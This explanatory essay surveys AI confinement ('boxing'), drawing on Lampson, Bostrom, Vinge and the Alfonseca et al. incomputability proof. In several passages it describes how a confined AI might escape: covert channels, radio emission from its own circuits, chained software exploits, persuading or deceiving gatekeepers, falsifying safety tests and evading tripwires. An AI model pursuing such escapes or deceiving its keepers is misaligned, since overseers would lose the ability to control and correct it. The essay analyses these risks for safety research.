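# AI in a Box: Could a Superintelligence Be Confined, and Would Confinement Prevent a Sudden Transition?

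## What keeping an AI in a box means

AI confinement is the proposal to isolate an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the world only through channels its keepers choose. In the simplest version, the AI runs on one computer in a closed room, and the computer has no network connection and controls no machinery. The only channel out is text, which one person uses to type questions and read the replies on a screen. Confinement is also called boxing or containment, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms.

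Software engineers do something similar every day with a sandbox, a restricted computing environment for running or testing a program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the secure containment of risky AI systems as a growing challenge, because such systems increasingly act on their own and reach the internet. The dispute over boxing, though, is mostly about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. The term here means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If such a machine were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend, they would want a barrier between it and the rest of the world.

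The gatekeeper is the person who reads the confined AI's output and can release the AI. The keepers may use the AI as an oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions".

The larger fear behind the proposal is a sudden transition. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) gave the name Singularity to the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology. He held that human affairs cannot be foreseen beyond that point, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. A hard takeoff is a transition to superintelligence that takes hours to months, and a soft takeoff is one that takes years to decades. The mechanism usually proposed for a hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI as good at AI research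 as its makers improves itself and so gets better at finding the next improvement. Babcock and colleagues report that experts disagree considerably about which kind to expect. A soft takeoff would give the people confining an AI time to learn by experiment what it does and fix the box as they go, but in a hard takeoff they would have to rely on the box they had already built.

### Isolating the machine and limiting the information

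Physical isolation removes an AI's means of acting, such as network cables, robot arms and radio. Limits on information restrict what passes through the channel that remains. According to Danaher's 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom considers physical isolation simple in principle but expects it to have weaknesses that its builders will not foresee. His example is that a computer can generate radio waves by moving electrons around in its own circuits, so it could transmit without an antenna, and the builders might need a metal enclosure to block the signal.

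Cutting every network connection, which engineers call an air gap, is only part of containing an AI. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human ability across most mental tasks. The paper defines a container as something that stops the AGI from tampering with its surroundings and keeps researchers' observations of it trustworthy. An air gap reduces the number of ways out, but it doesn't stop the AGI from altering the test records or the hardware. An AGI that falsifies its own safety tests defeats the purpose of confinement even if it never escapes. Developers may also weaken the air gap by making an unplanned connection to get round a technical problem.

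In the design that limits information most, the AI receives questions by teletype and can answer only yes or no. A person still reads the answers, and Bostrom argues that any interaction with a person compromises the isolation, because people can be manipulated. The AI has much less room to persuade someone with a single yes or no than in a free conversation. Babcock and colleagues concluded that nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AGI above some level of intelligence, and that above a still higher level, people should handle even its log files with great care.

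They sort containment by how much it burdens the developers or limits the AGI. Light containment gives the developers about as much trouble as a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the AGI or the work on it, and heavy containment severely hinders its use. A rule that the AGI may answer only a few multiple-choice questions counts as heavy. They consider this rule effective against an AGI that might talk its way out, but it removes much of the reason for building the AGI.

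### Confinement among the methods of control

Bostrom describes the control of an advanced AI as a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when they know things you do not. The sponsors of an AI project have this difficulty with their engineers, and the engineers have a stranger version of it with the machine. His remedies fall into two families. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants. Confinement belongs to capability control, which has four members:

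- Boxing: keep contact between the AI and the outside world to a minimum.
- Incentives: arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goals.
- Stunting: hold down its abilities, for instance with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow supply of data.
- Tripwires: watch its behaviour, its abilities and its internal processing, and shut it down if something dangerous appears.

The incentive method is the least obvious of these, and Danaher illustrates it with an example from Bostrom. The keepers build an AI whose final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers, which they hand over one at a time and can destroy. The first string gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. All the later strings together add only about a hundredth as much as the next one, so the AI would gain almost nothing from a long plot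 to seize the whole supply. It obeys if it believes that disobedience carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string and obedience less than 1%. Bostrom had doubts about his own scheme, partly because the AI might come to distrust the people who hold the strings and take precautions against them.

Stunting an AI too little leaves it able to overcome the handicap, but stunting it too much makes it an ordinary piece of software. Withholding data is no more reliable, because a very capable AI might infer a great deal from a few facts. Bostrom considers tripwires useful during development, but an advanced AI might evade them, and impatient developers might ignore them. Boxing and tripwires work better together. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI with full control of its own hardware could remove its tripwires, while a container with internal barriers could put them out of its reach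 and keep it from learning what they are.

The same three researchers see containment as a way to test machines while people work on motivation selection, not as a long-term solution. They mainly have in mind work on value learning and corrigibility. In value learning, the AI learns what people value and acts to further it. A corrigible AI helps its makers find and correct its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AI with both properties would need no box. But the researchers think developers are very unlikely to get this right at the first attempt, and a developer who cannot yet tell whether an AI has the right motives needs somewhere to keep it.

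### From Good's condition to Lampson's problem

People have hoped to control machines smarter than themselves for about as long as computers have existed. In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though he added that humans as a species would feel greatly humbled even then (Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Elsewhere that year he was less confident, and said he expected the machines to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

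The statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument that later writers built on. Good (1966), in a paper that most authors date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to Gizmodo, quotations often drop this proviso. It allows people to switch the machine on before they know how to control it and then learn the method from the machine. This works only if the machine's advice is honest, and people would have to judge that advice despite being less intelligent than the machine, as would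 a gatekeeper reading an oracle's answers.

The term "confinement" came from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and fears that it will pass the data to the program's owner. He asked how to constrain a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller. Blocking its access to files and messages is not enough, because the owner has to receive a bill for the service, and the figures on the bill can encode some of the data. The program can also vary how much computing it does, which changes the speed of the whole computer, and another program running at the same time can observe the changes. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, meaning one that was not intended to transfer information at all. A covert channel may be slow and noisy, but a suitable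 code makes it reliable as long as the program has any effect on the system's performance.

Confinement would be guaranteed if the program could not call any other program. Lampson found this rule "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. In his workable scheme, the customer trusts the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages everything else, and its programmers list every possible channel and block each one. Blocking a channel can mean slowing the program down or generating false activity to hide the real pattern. Lampson thought the number of channels "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and believed that trustworthy supervisors were possible, but he doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He suggested that where blocking a channel completely would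 take too many resources, the customer could accept some leakage and limit its rate.

Anyone who boxes an AI faces the same incomplete list of channels and the same drawbacks to closing them. But in Lampson's problem, the channel from the program to its caller is harmless because the data already belong to the caller. With a confined superintelligence, the caller is the gatekeeper, and what appears on the gatekeeper's screen is a large part of the danger. A perfect solution to Lampson's problem would leave that channel open. Lampson also mentioned a related risk, that the program might not perform as advertised, and saw no general technical remedy except certifying the program.

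The idea entered the debate about AI in the 1980s, when the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge replied in 1993 that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later played a boxed AI in conversations with volunteers acting as gatekeepers. In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described an "AI confinement problem" using terms from computer security. Boxing and the objections to it were already familiar when Bostrom published his taxonomy in 2014.

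### Four ways a box could fail to prevent a transition

An AI can escape its box through a software flaw or a channel that nobody thought to close, even if it isn't hostile to people. Babcock and colleagues imagine a highly capable AI whose only aim is a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. To raise its score, it exploits a bug in the game to run its own code, then a flaw in the surrounding software to run code on the host computer. It has then left two restricted environments and may discover that the internet exists.

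Even if the box is secure, its keepers can release the AI. They might do so because the AI has deceived or persuaded them, or because they have decided for themselves that it would be worth more free.

A confined AI's answers can be enough to cause a sudden transition if people outside carry out what it recommends. Good described something close to this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), before his better-known paper. He called such machines "oracles" and wanted there to be only one eventually, controlled by the United Nations. He still expected explosive progress in science, with major medical advances every month and human scientists perhaps playing a lesser role. He also foresaw overpopulation and unemployment, and thought the machines would have to suggest political and economic measures to compensate for the problems their existence had caused.

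Confining one AI doesn't stop another developer from building an unconfined one. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, says that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, so an unconstrained one will overtake it once another developer is less careful. The guide compares these methods to a slowdown in AI research, which helps while people look for something better. It adds that this view may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as a free one or might help make the situation more stable. Bostrom also argues, and *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) repeats, that if developers stunt one system enough, some other system will set off the intelligence explosion.

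Measures against one of these failures can make another more likely. A narrower channel gives the AI fewer ways to leak and less room to persuade, but it also makes the answers less useful, so people are more tempted to release the AI or build a less restricted one. Critics and defenders of confinement disagree about which failure matters. Those who think confinement is hopeless in practice mostly point to leaks and persuadable gatekeepers, and some theorists have looked for a proof that no general method of containment can exist. Designers of oracles reply that both risks may be manageable if the questions are limited enough. Other critics grant that the box might never leak and the gatekeeper might never give way, but they still expect the transition, some because of what the answers would make possible and others because of what other developers are building.

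## Vinge's case that confinement fails

Vinge (1993) objects to confinement in only a few sentences of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a NASA symposium that March. The objection is part of his discussion of whether people could avoid the Singularity. He first allows that it may never happen, perhaps because brains compute so much more than engineers assume that hardware never catches up. If it can happen, he argues, it will, because each advance in automation is so valuable to businesses and armies that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. The remaining hope was Drexler's proposal to build the machine and confine it, which Vinge described as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". He had little faith in Good's version either, and thought such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

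As Vinge understood him, Drexler had two kinds of restraint in mind, physical confinement and rules. Vinge gave a separate argument against each.

### The prisoner and the slow masters

The argument against physical confinement is a thought experiment. You are confined to your house, with only limited data access to your masters outside, and they think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had "little doubt" that over a period of years, as you experience them, you could get yourself out. Set out in steps, with the unstated ones filled in, the argument runs:

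1. The confined machine is about as clever as a person and thinks a million times faster than its keepers.
2. Some information passes between the machine and the keepers.
3. The machine wants to get out.
4. The keepers act on at least some of what it tells them.
5. A mind of human quality with years to think could find a way to use this contact to free itself.
6. Those years pass very quickly for the keepers, so the confinement soon fails.

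Vinge states the first two premises. He only implies the third through the word "yourself", because a reader who imagines being locked up also imagines wanting to leave, and a machine might have no such wish. The fourth is fairly safe, since keepers who meant to ignore everything the machine told them would have had no reason to build it. The argument depends mostly on the fifth, which Vinge supports only by appealing to the reader's sense of what anyone could do with so much time. He claims only that confinement is impractical. His argument doesn't rule out confinement in a box with no output at all, but nobody could use the machine inside.

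Vinge published two versions of the passage, which differ in how the prisoner gets out. In the symposium text, the prisoner comes up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". In the revision for the winter 1993 issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, he wrote only that the prisoner could come up with "a way to escape". The earlier wording describes a mechanism in which the masters have reason to follow the advice, and following it frees the prisoner as a side effect. Because they never decide to open the door, neither a stronger lock nor a firm resolve to refuse all requests for release would help them. The later wording covers any route, including a software flaw or a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. It is easier to accept, because only one route has to work, but it gives the masters much less guidance on what to guard against. When Vinge added comments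 to the essay in 2003, he left the shorter version of this passage unchanged.

### What a factor of a million means

Vinge gives the ratio and leaves the sums to the reader. If the prisoner thinks *k* times as fast as the masters, a period *t* outside lasts *k* × *t* for the prisoner. With *k* at one million:

| Time for the masters | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
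| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | 57,000 years |

A year of the prisoner's thought takes 32 seconds outside. If a master types at 40 words a minute, the prisoner waits about 17 days for each word. A master who spends ten minutes considering a reply gives the prisoner 19 years to prepare the next message.

Vinge's factor of a million is only an example, introduced with the word "say". The argument weakens gradually as the factor shrinks. At a thousand, a year of thought for the prisoner takes about nine hours of outside time, and the masters might notice something odd over the several days that a long plan would take. If the prisoner had no speed advantage, the masters would have just as many years to inspect the house and change the locks.

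Vinge also expected such a mind to wear out, probably within "a few weeks of outside time". He does not explain the figure, but elsewhere in the essay he writes that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. A mind running a million times faster than its masters would live through a few thousand years in a day or two of outside time, so by that reckoning it would wear out sooner than he says. This would make little difference to the masters, because the mind would need only years of its own time to plan its escape.

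### What thought alone can yield

The prisoner's extra speed gives it far more time to think about each fact it receives from outside, but doesn't make new facts arrive any faster. If the masters send in a thousand words a day, the prisoner receives roughly one word every 2.7 years of subjective time. If it asks them to grow a bacterial culture for three days and report the result, it waits about 8,200 years.

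Vinge's general view of intelligence makes the prisoner's escape seem more likely. He notes that animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. He expected superhuman machines to run such simulations at much higher speeds. But a simulation depends on the facts that go into it. Someone with enough time could prove a theorem by thought alone, or find a flaw in a program whose code they had. They could not work out in the same way which of several possible people is reading the messages today, or whether the house has a second lock on the outside. The prisoner would have to find out by asking, or devise a plan that works either way.

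How much the shortage of data hinders a real machine depends largely on what it knew before it was confined. Vinge's prisoner has presumably lived in the world and knows how houses work and what people want. A machine that had learned from a large body of human writing would have a similar start. Its keepers could prevent this by withholding such material, though Bostrom warns that a capable AI might infer a great deal from a few facts. A machine can also experiment at its own speed on the computer it runs on. So the shortage of data protects the keepers better against plans that depend on particular people than against an attack on the box's software.

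A larger gap in Vinge's argument is that the masters in his story never interrupt the prisoner. The keepers of an ordinary computer program could pause it while they read or thought. If they ran it for one second per question, it would have 11.6 days to work on each answer. They could also restore it to the same saved state after each answer, so that it remembered nothing of its earlier work. A thousand questions would then give it nearly 32 years of thought in total, but never more than 11.6 days at a stretch, so it would not have the "period of years" that Vinge's prisoner relies on.

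Rationing still leaves some escape routes open. Eleven days may be enough time to compose a persuasive message. Even if the machine forgets its earlier answers, the keepers remember them, and may repeat them in later questions or build something from them. A restored copy is the same mind, so it might arrive at the same plan each time and contribute another piece of it. Rationing also works only if the keepers know how fast the machine thinks and have put the switch beyond its reach. But these objections are much weaker than the claim that confinement is impractical by its nature, because they apply to particular arrangements and an engineer might answer some of them.

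### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge called the prisoner's advantage "weak superhumanity", meaning a mind of human quality that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, though he admitted he could not say precisely what it would be like. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life, and he clearly expected the answer to be no. He allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

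He kept to the distinction later. In a message that the economist Robin Hanson forwarded to a mailing list, *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) discussed uploading, the idea of copying a human mind into a computer. He wrote that speeding up an upload would, in the simplest case, give only weak superhumanity. The upload's own mind would not become much greater, but outsiders would still be dealing with something superhuman.

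Vinge's prisoner is only weakly superhuman, a mind like ours that runs faster. He can be read as arguing that if such a mind could escape through speed alone, a better one surely could. His comparison with a dog makes this argument less secure. A fast dog never reaches human insight because that insight is beyond dogs. If escaping a well-made box were beyond human ability in the same sense, a fast human mind would not manage it either, even in ten thousand years. Vinge's argument therefore requires an escape that a person could in principle devise. That is quite plausible where the weak point is another person, since people talk their way past guards without superhuman help. It is less obvious for a box whose keepers read almost nothing the prisoner writes.

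Strong superhumanity would remove much of the protection that rationing gives, because stopping the clock takes away extra time, and a strongly superhuman mind does not depend on that for its advantage. Such a mind would also make Drexler's plan harder to carry out, because his keepers have to examine the machine's results before using them. Vinge held that progress in a superhuman world would be less understandable than any past advance, and keepers can do little to check a result they don't understand.

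Several people disputed this when Hanson collected commentaries on the essay in 1998. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no decisive counterargument. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more moderate picture increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with an extraordinarily good "intuition" working underneath. Keepers could perhaps converse intelligibly with such a mind, but they would have more trouble understanding its intuition. The conscious part might not know where its ideas came from, and an honest explanation of an answer could leave out most of what had produced it.

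### Rules and competition

Vinge's second argument is about rules built into the machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. He treats such rules as another form of confinement, although in Bostrom's later scheme they would be closer to motivation selection. Vinge argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly inferior to an unrestricted one, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. He does not claim that the machine would break the rules.

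Vinge still found the idea of a rule-bound superintelligence attractive. He pictured a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, able to satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. But he added "whatever that means" after "safe wish", and anyone writing the rules would have to define the term.

The argument depends on a trade-off between safety and ability, which seems right for broad prohibitions. A rule against any action that might injure someone would exclude most of surgery and a good part of engineering. A narrow rule, such as one against altering the machine's own hardware, might barely reduce its ability. Vinge also assumes that competitors will choose ability over safety, which is less certain than he makes it sound. An army wants a weapon that obeys it, and a company gains nothing from a machine it cannot control. But a developer who underestimates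 the danger, or who fears a rival's success more than an accident, may still choose ability.

Vinge directs his argument about competition at rules, but it also applies to a physical box. If the keepers tighten the box until the prisoner cannot get out, their competitors have more to gain by building a looser one. Each of his two arguments therefore covers cases the other misses, and the one about competition is stronger because it does not require the prisoner to outwit anyone.

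Vinge held this view of competition for the rest of his life. In a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that attempts to suppress a technology almost never succeed. They tend to leave the technology with the military or some other elite, and the planning with "self-appointed experts". When Marshall, in *time will tell*, asked him why vigilant people could not shut the machines down whenever they began to look dangerous, he answered that this might be possible but would be very difficult. Better computing helps with almost everything people do, and he thought that only a nuclear war or a comparable disaster could stop or slow it. He was talking about bans in both interviews, but a box that makes a machine less useful meets the same resistance.

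### How fast the transition might come

Vinge's estimates of the speed of a hard takeoff vary, but all are short. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that the human era would end perhaps a month or two after the first superhuman machine, or perhaps a day or two. In 2003 he estimated a few hundred hours. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. In an interview in Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), he gave a range of a few hours to a few months.

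Vinge thought the event would probably surprise even the people who caused it. In the 1993 essay, he imagines the researchers protesting afterwards that all their previous models were "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In the 2005 talk, he lists a hard takeoff as the side effect of "some random, innocent experiment". In 2008, he described a group working through the variations of a general theory until one experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours (quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*).

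This makes confinement difficult regardless of how good the machine is at escaping, because its keepers have to close the box before it becomes dangerous. If all its predecessors were harmless and there is no warning of the change, the keepers have no particular reason to close the box that day, and the decisive experiment may run on an ordinary networked computer. To prevent this, they would have to confine every experiment that might conceivably succeed, including thousands that come to nothing. They also could not count on having a long period to practise on machines of roughly human ability. Vinge's answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans was "Yes, but only briefly", which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) quote at the start of their chapter on the intelligence explosion.

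His evidence for such speed was thin, and he presented it as an analogy. He told Orban that the most recent event of comparable size was the rise of humans among the animals. Even Stone Age hunters changed their methods far faster than their prey could evolve a defence, and something smarter than humans might have a similar advantage over them. He also mentioned Slammer, a computer worm that by his recollection reached nearly every vulnerable machine in the world in about 20 minutes. The comparison with early humans supports a large difference in speed but not a figure in hours, and the hunters' advance took many thousands of years. Slammer shows how quickly a finished program can copy itself across a network, but becoming more intelligent may need new hardware, or experiments that nobody can hurry.

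Vinge sounded more convinced at some times than at others. In his 1998 replies he expected a very fast transition and hoped for a slow one. In the 2005 talk he called the hard takeoff plausible and "even" likely. In 2008 he told Orban that most of his friends who discussed the Singularity found it terribly unlikely, and that he was claiming only that it was imaginable. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) preferred a different precedent, the Cambrian Explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years. He thought the coming era might bring as much variety in decades, which is very quick for evolution but a soft takeoff by his own definition.

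Vinge also took seriously the possibility that there would be no Singularity. Programmers might never learn to manage very large systems, and he proposed a half-joking law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each millionfold increase in hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what the software can do. In September 1998, he ranked this failure as the second most likely possibility. The most likely, he thought, was a very hard takeoff in "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning networks of huge numbers of small processors. Such a network has no single machine to put in a box, so confinement would be useless against it.

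Vinge feared a hard takeoff mainly because it would leave no chance to plan. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it would be more like a natural disaster than a social change. The worst case in his 2003 comments is an arms race between two nations, each with its own secret project. Decades' worth of spying and counter-spying might happen in the last few hours, and people might surrender all control to machines with very destructive goals. He had written in 1998 that this "might be a real extinction event". But he saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff.

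Since Vinge thought people could neither prevent nor confine the Singularity, he advised them to influence how it began. His preferred method was intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more capable. He hoped it would let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, even if it did not slow those events down. His friend Mike Gannis argued that this method had its own dangers because humans carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history, and that a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Vinge accepted the point, and suggested encouraging public research and spreading the benefits as widely as possible.

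### Escape and influence

In both versions of Vinge's 1993 argument, the confined mind escapes. He does not argue there that an AI could stay in its box and still bring about a strange and unprecedented transition. He does not discuss boxed machines in his 2005 and 2010 talks or in the interviews with Orban, Marshall and Roland Berger.

His original wording comes close to the idea, however. The prisoner's advice has to be good enough for the masters to follow, and each time they follow it they change something outside the house. A prisoner who thought about each decision for years and gave equally good advice, but never used it to escape, would still direct much of what the masters did. Vinge also expected progress to become much faster once a greater-than-human intelligence was driving it, which does not depend on where the intelligence is kept. But he treated the advice as a means of escape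 and did not ask how it would change the world if the prisoner stayed confined.

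## The proof that containment cannot be computed

Vinge claimed only that confinement is impractical. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that it is impossible in principle, because of limits on what any computer can calculate. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published their revised version in 2021 under almost the same title.

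They use "containment" in an unusual sense. By their definition, a machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. This is a filter that checks each run of the machine in advance, whereas a box confines the machine regardless of what it is about to do. Their theorem is about whether anyone could build a perfect filter.

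### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten stops at zero, but one that keeps adding one to a number never stops. The halting problem is to find a method that correctly predicts, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Running the program is not enough, because one that is still going after a year may stop later or may never stop.

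In 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no such method exists. A modern version of Turing's argument supposes that somebody has written a perfect halt-checker. You could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If the checker's answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about at least one program and is not perfect.

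The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every input. Many individual programs, such as the countdown, are still easy to predict. To prove that another question is undecidable, mathematicians usually show that a method for answering it would also solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues did this for the question of whether a program will harm people.

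### From halting to harm

The proof uses three short programs, in which R stands for the machine's program and D for the data it receives from the world:

- Harm(R, D) gives the answer TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not.
- Control(R, D) first runs Harm. It blocks R if the answer is TRUE and lets R run if the answer is FALSE.
- HaltHarm(T, I) runs some program T on an input I. If T ever finishes, HaltHarm then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

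The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Ask it about HaltHarm, with any program T and input I.
3. If T stops on I, HaltHarm reaches its second instruction and people come to harm. If T never stops, HaltHarm never gets that far.
4. T cannot harm anyone by itself, because it is a Turing machine, an abstract computer that has no contact with the outside world.
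5. Harm therefore gives the answer TRUE exactly when T stops on I.
6. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible, so Harm does not exist.

Control cannot work perfectly without Harm. To extend this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program from a description of it. In support, they cite Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. They also assume that the superintelligence's input could include anything such a machine can run, and that its programming language has at least one operation that harms humans. Predicting what the superintelligence will do on every possible input is then as hard as predicting what every program will do, so they conclude that containment is "incomputable".

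Turing's remark also exposes a gap in the argument. A man with a pencil could work through any program T and then hit somebody, but most people would refuse those instructions. The assumption is about what a superintelligence can do, but the proof needs inputs that would make it run T to the end and then do harm. The proof does not cover a machine that would refuse on every input, although its keepers would still have to show that it would always refuse.

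### A program that tests Goldbach's conjecture

In 1742 the mathematician Christian Goldbach proposed a conjecture whose modern form is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 + 7. Suppose a program checks each even number in turn, starting at 4, for a pair of primes that add up to it. If it ever reaches a number with no such pair, it runs HarmHumans().

Each step is simple, and the whole program would fit on a page. The program does harm only if the conjecture is false; otherwise it searches forever. A perfect harm-checker would therefore have to settle a question that resisted proof for more than 250 years, as well as every other conjecture that a search could refute.

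The example shows how much knowledge a perfect checker would need, but it doesn't prove that harm is undecidable. The right answer for this program is either TRUE or FALSE, and a proof of the conjecture would settle it for this program but not for all the others. Someone guarding a real computer wouldn't need to do the mathematics. They could read the last instruction and refuse to run the program, or they could make the search end at one million, delete the last instruction and run what remains. If that run finds a pair for each of the 499,999 even numbers in the range, the program with the limit is harmless even with the last instruction restored.

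### What the theorem leaves open

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), soon after the journal version appeared. It traces the core of the proof to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Even the question of whether a program accepts exactly one password is undecidable in this sense.

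Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers want to know about a particular program. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. The added assumption need not hold either, because engineers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Such an AI could still surpass humans at every problem people want solved, since those problems are not arbitrary.

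The theorem also applies only to a filter that has to allow every harmless run and block every harmful one. It does not rule out a filter that blocks every harmful program but also refuses some harmless ones. The simplest such filter refuses everything, and a better one runs a program only when somebody has proved it safe. Both prevent harm but may refuse useful programs, and the theorem does not measure how much usefulness a keeper must give up.

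Alfonseca and colleagues partly acknowledge this in the journal version. The proof and the added assumption are unchanged from the 2016 preprint, but the abstract now calls "total containment" impossible instead of "such containment". In a new passage, they note that people have made progress on other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions. They write that, at best, keepers would have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They do not mention that a cautious filter can err only by refusing safe programs, so that it never passes a dangerous one.

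The fourth step of the proof assumes that a program can run for any length of time without affecting anyone. This is true of a Turing machine, which exists only on paper. On a real computer, T might leak information through a covert channel or send out radio waves, as in Bostrom's example. The proof that containment is impossible therefore assumes perfect isolation. The journal version opens its argument with a perfectly confined superintelligence and the question of whether experts could verify that it is harmless enough to release.

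The theorem therefore bears on the decision to let the AI out of the box, but it gives no reason to expect the box to fail. It also affects a gatekeeper's daily work, because an oracle's answer may be a program that people outside will run, and no procedure can judge every such program correctly.

Turing machines also have unlimited memory, which real computers lack. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no new input can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. So its halting problem can be decided by running it for 2ⁿ steps. But a kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, far more than any computer could work through. For real machines, then, the obstacle to a perfect check is the time it might take.

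### Whether a useful machine could be simple enough to check

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection that engineers deal only with particular programs. They agree that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted kinds of program and input, such as those used in train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence restricted in this way would not be worth building. To help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, it would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input, and a Turing-complete language, in which programmers can write any program.

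The point about language is weak, since the countdown program can also be written in a Turing-complete language and is trivial to check. The point about input is much stronger, because anyone trying to prove that a machine advising on an epidemic will do no harm would have to define harm formally and model how governments and patients would respond to the advice. That looks extremely difficult even without a theorem. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls their unintended consequences "a great potential source of risk".

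Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver to suggest how quickly analysis becomes hard. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. The five-state record they cite is 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, and the six-state record is more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols. They think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, would be harder to judge. But people search for busy beavers because their behaviour is extreme, whereas engineers usually try to write programs they can follow. The mathematician Tibor Radó's proof, which the journal version discusses, also leaves open the possibility that people could find the busy beaver for any given number of states, though they would need ever more complex methods as the number grows.

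Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people run billions of programs every day without proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that nothing terrible will happen. They write that it "is not obvious" whether that confidence would extend to a superintelligence, and computability theory cannot answer the question. This conclusion is more modest than their title suggests, and CSER could accept most of it.

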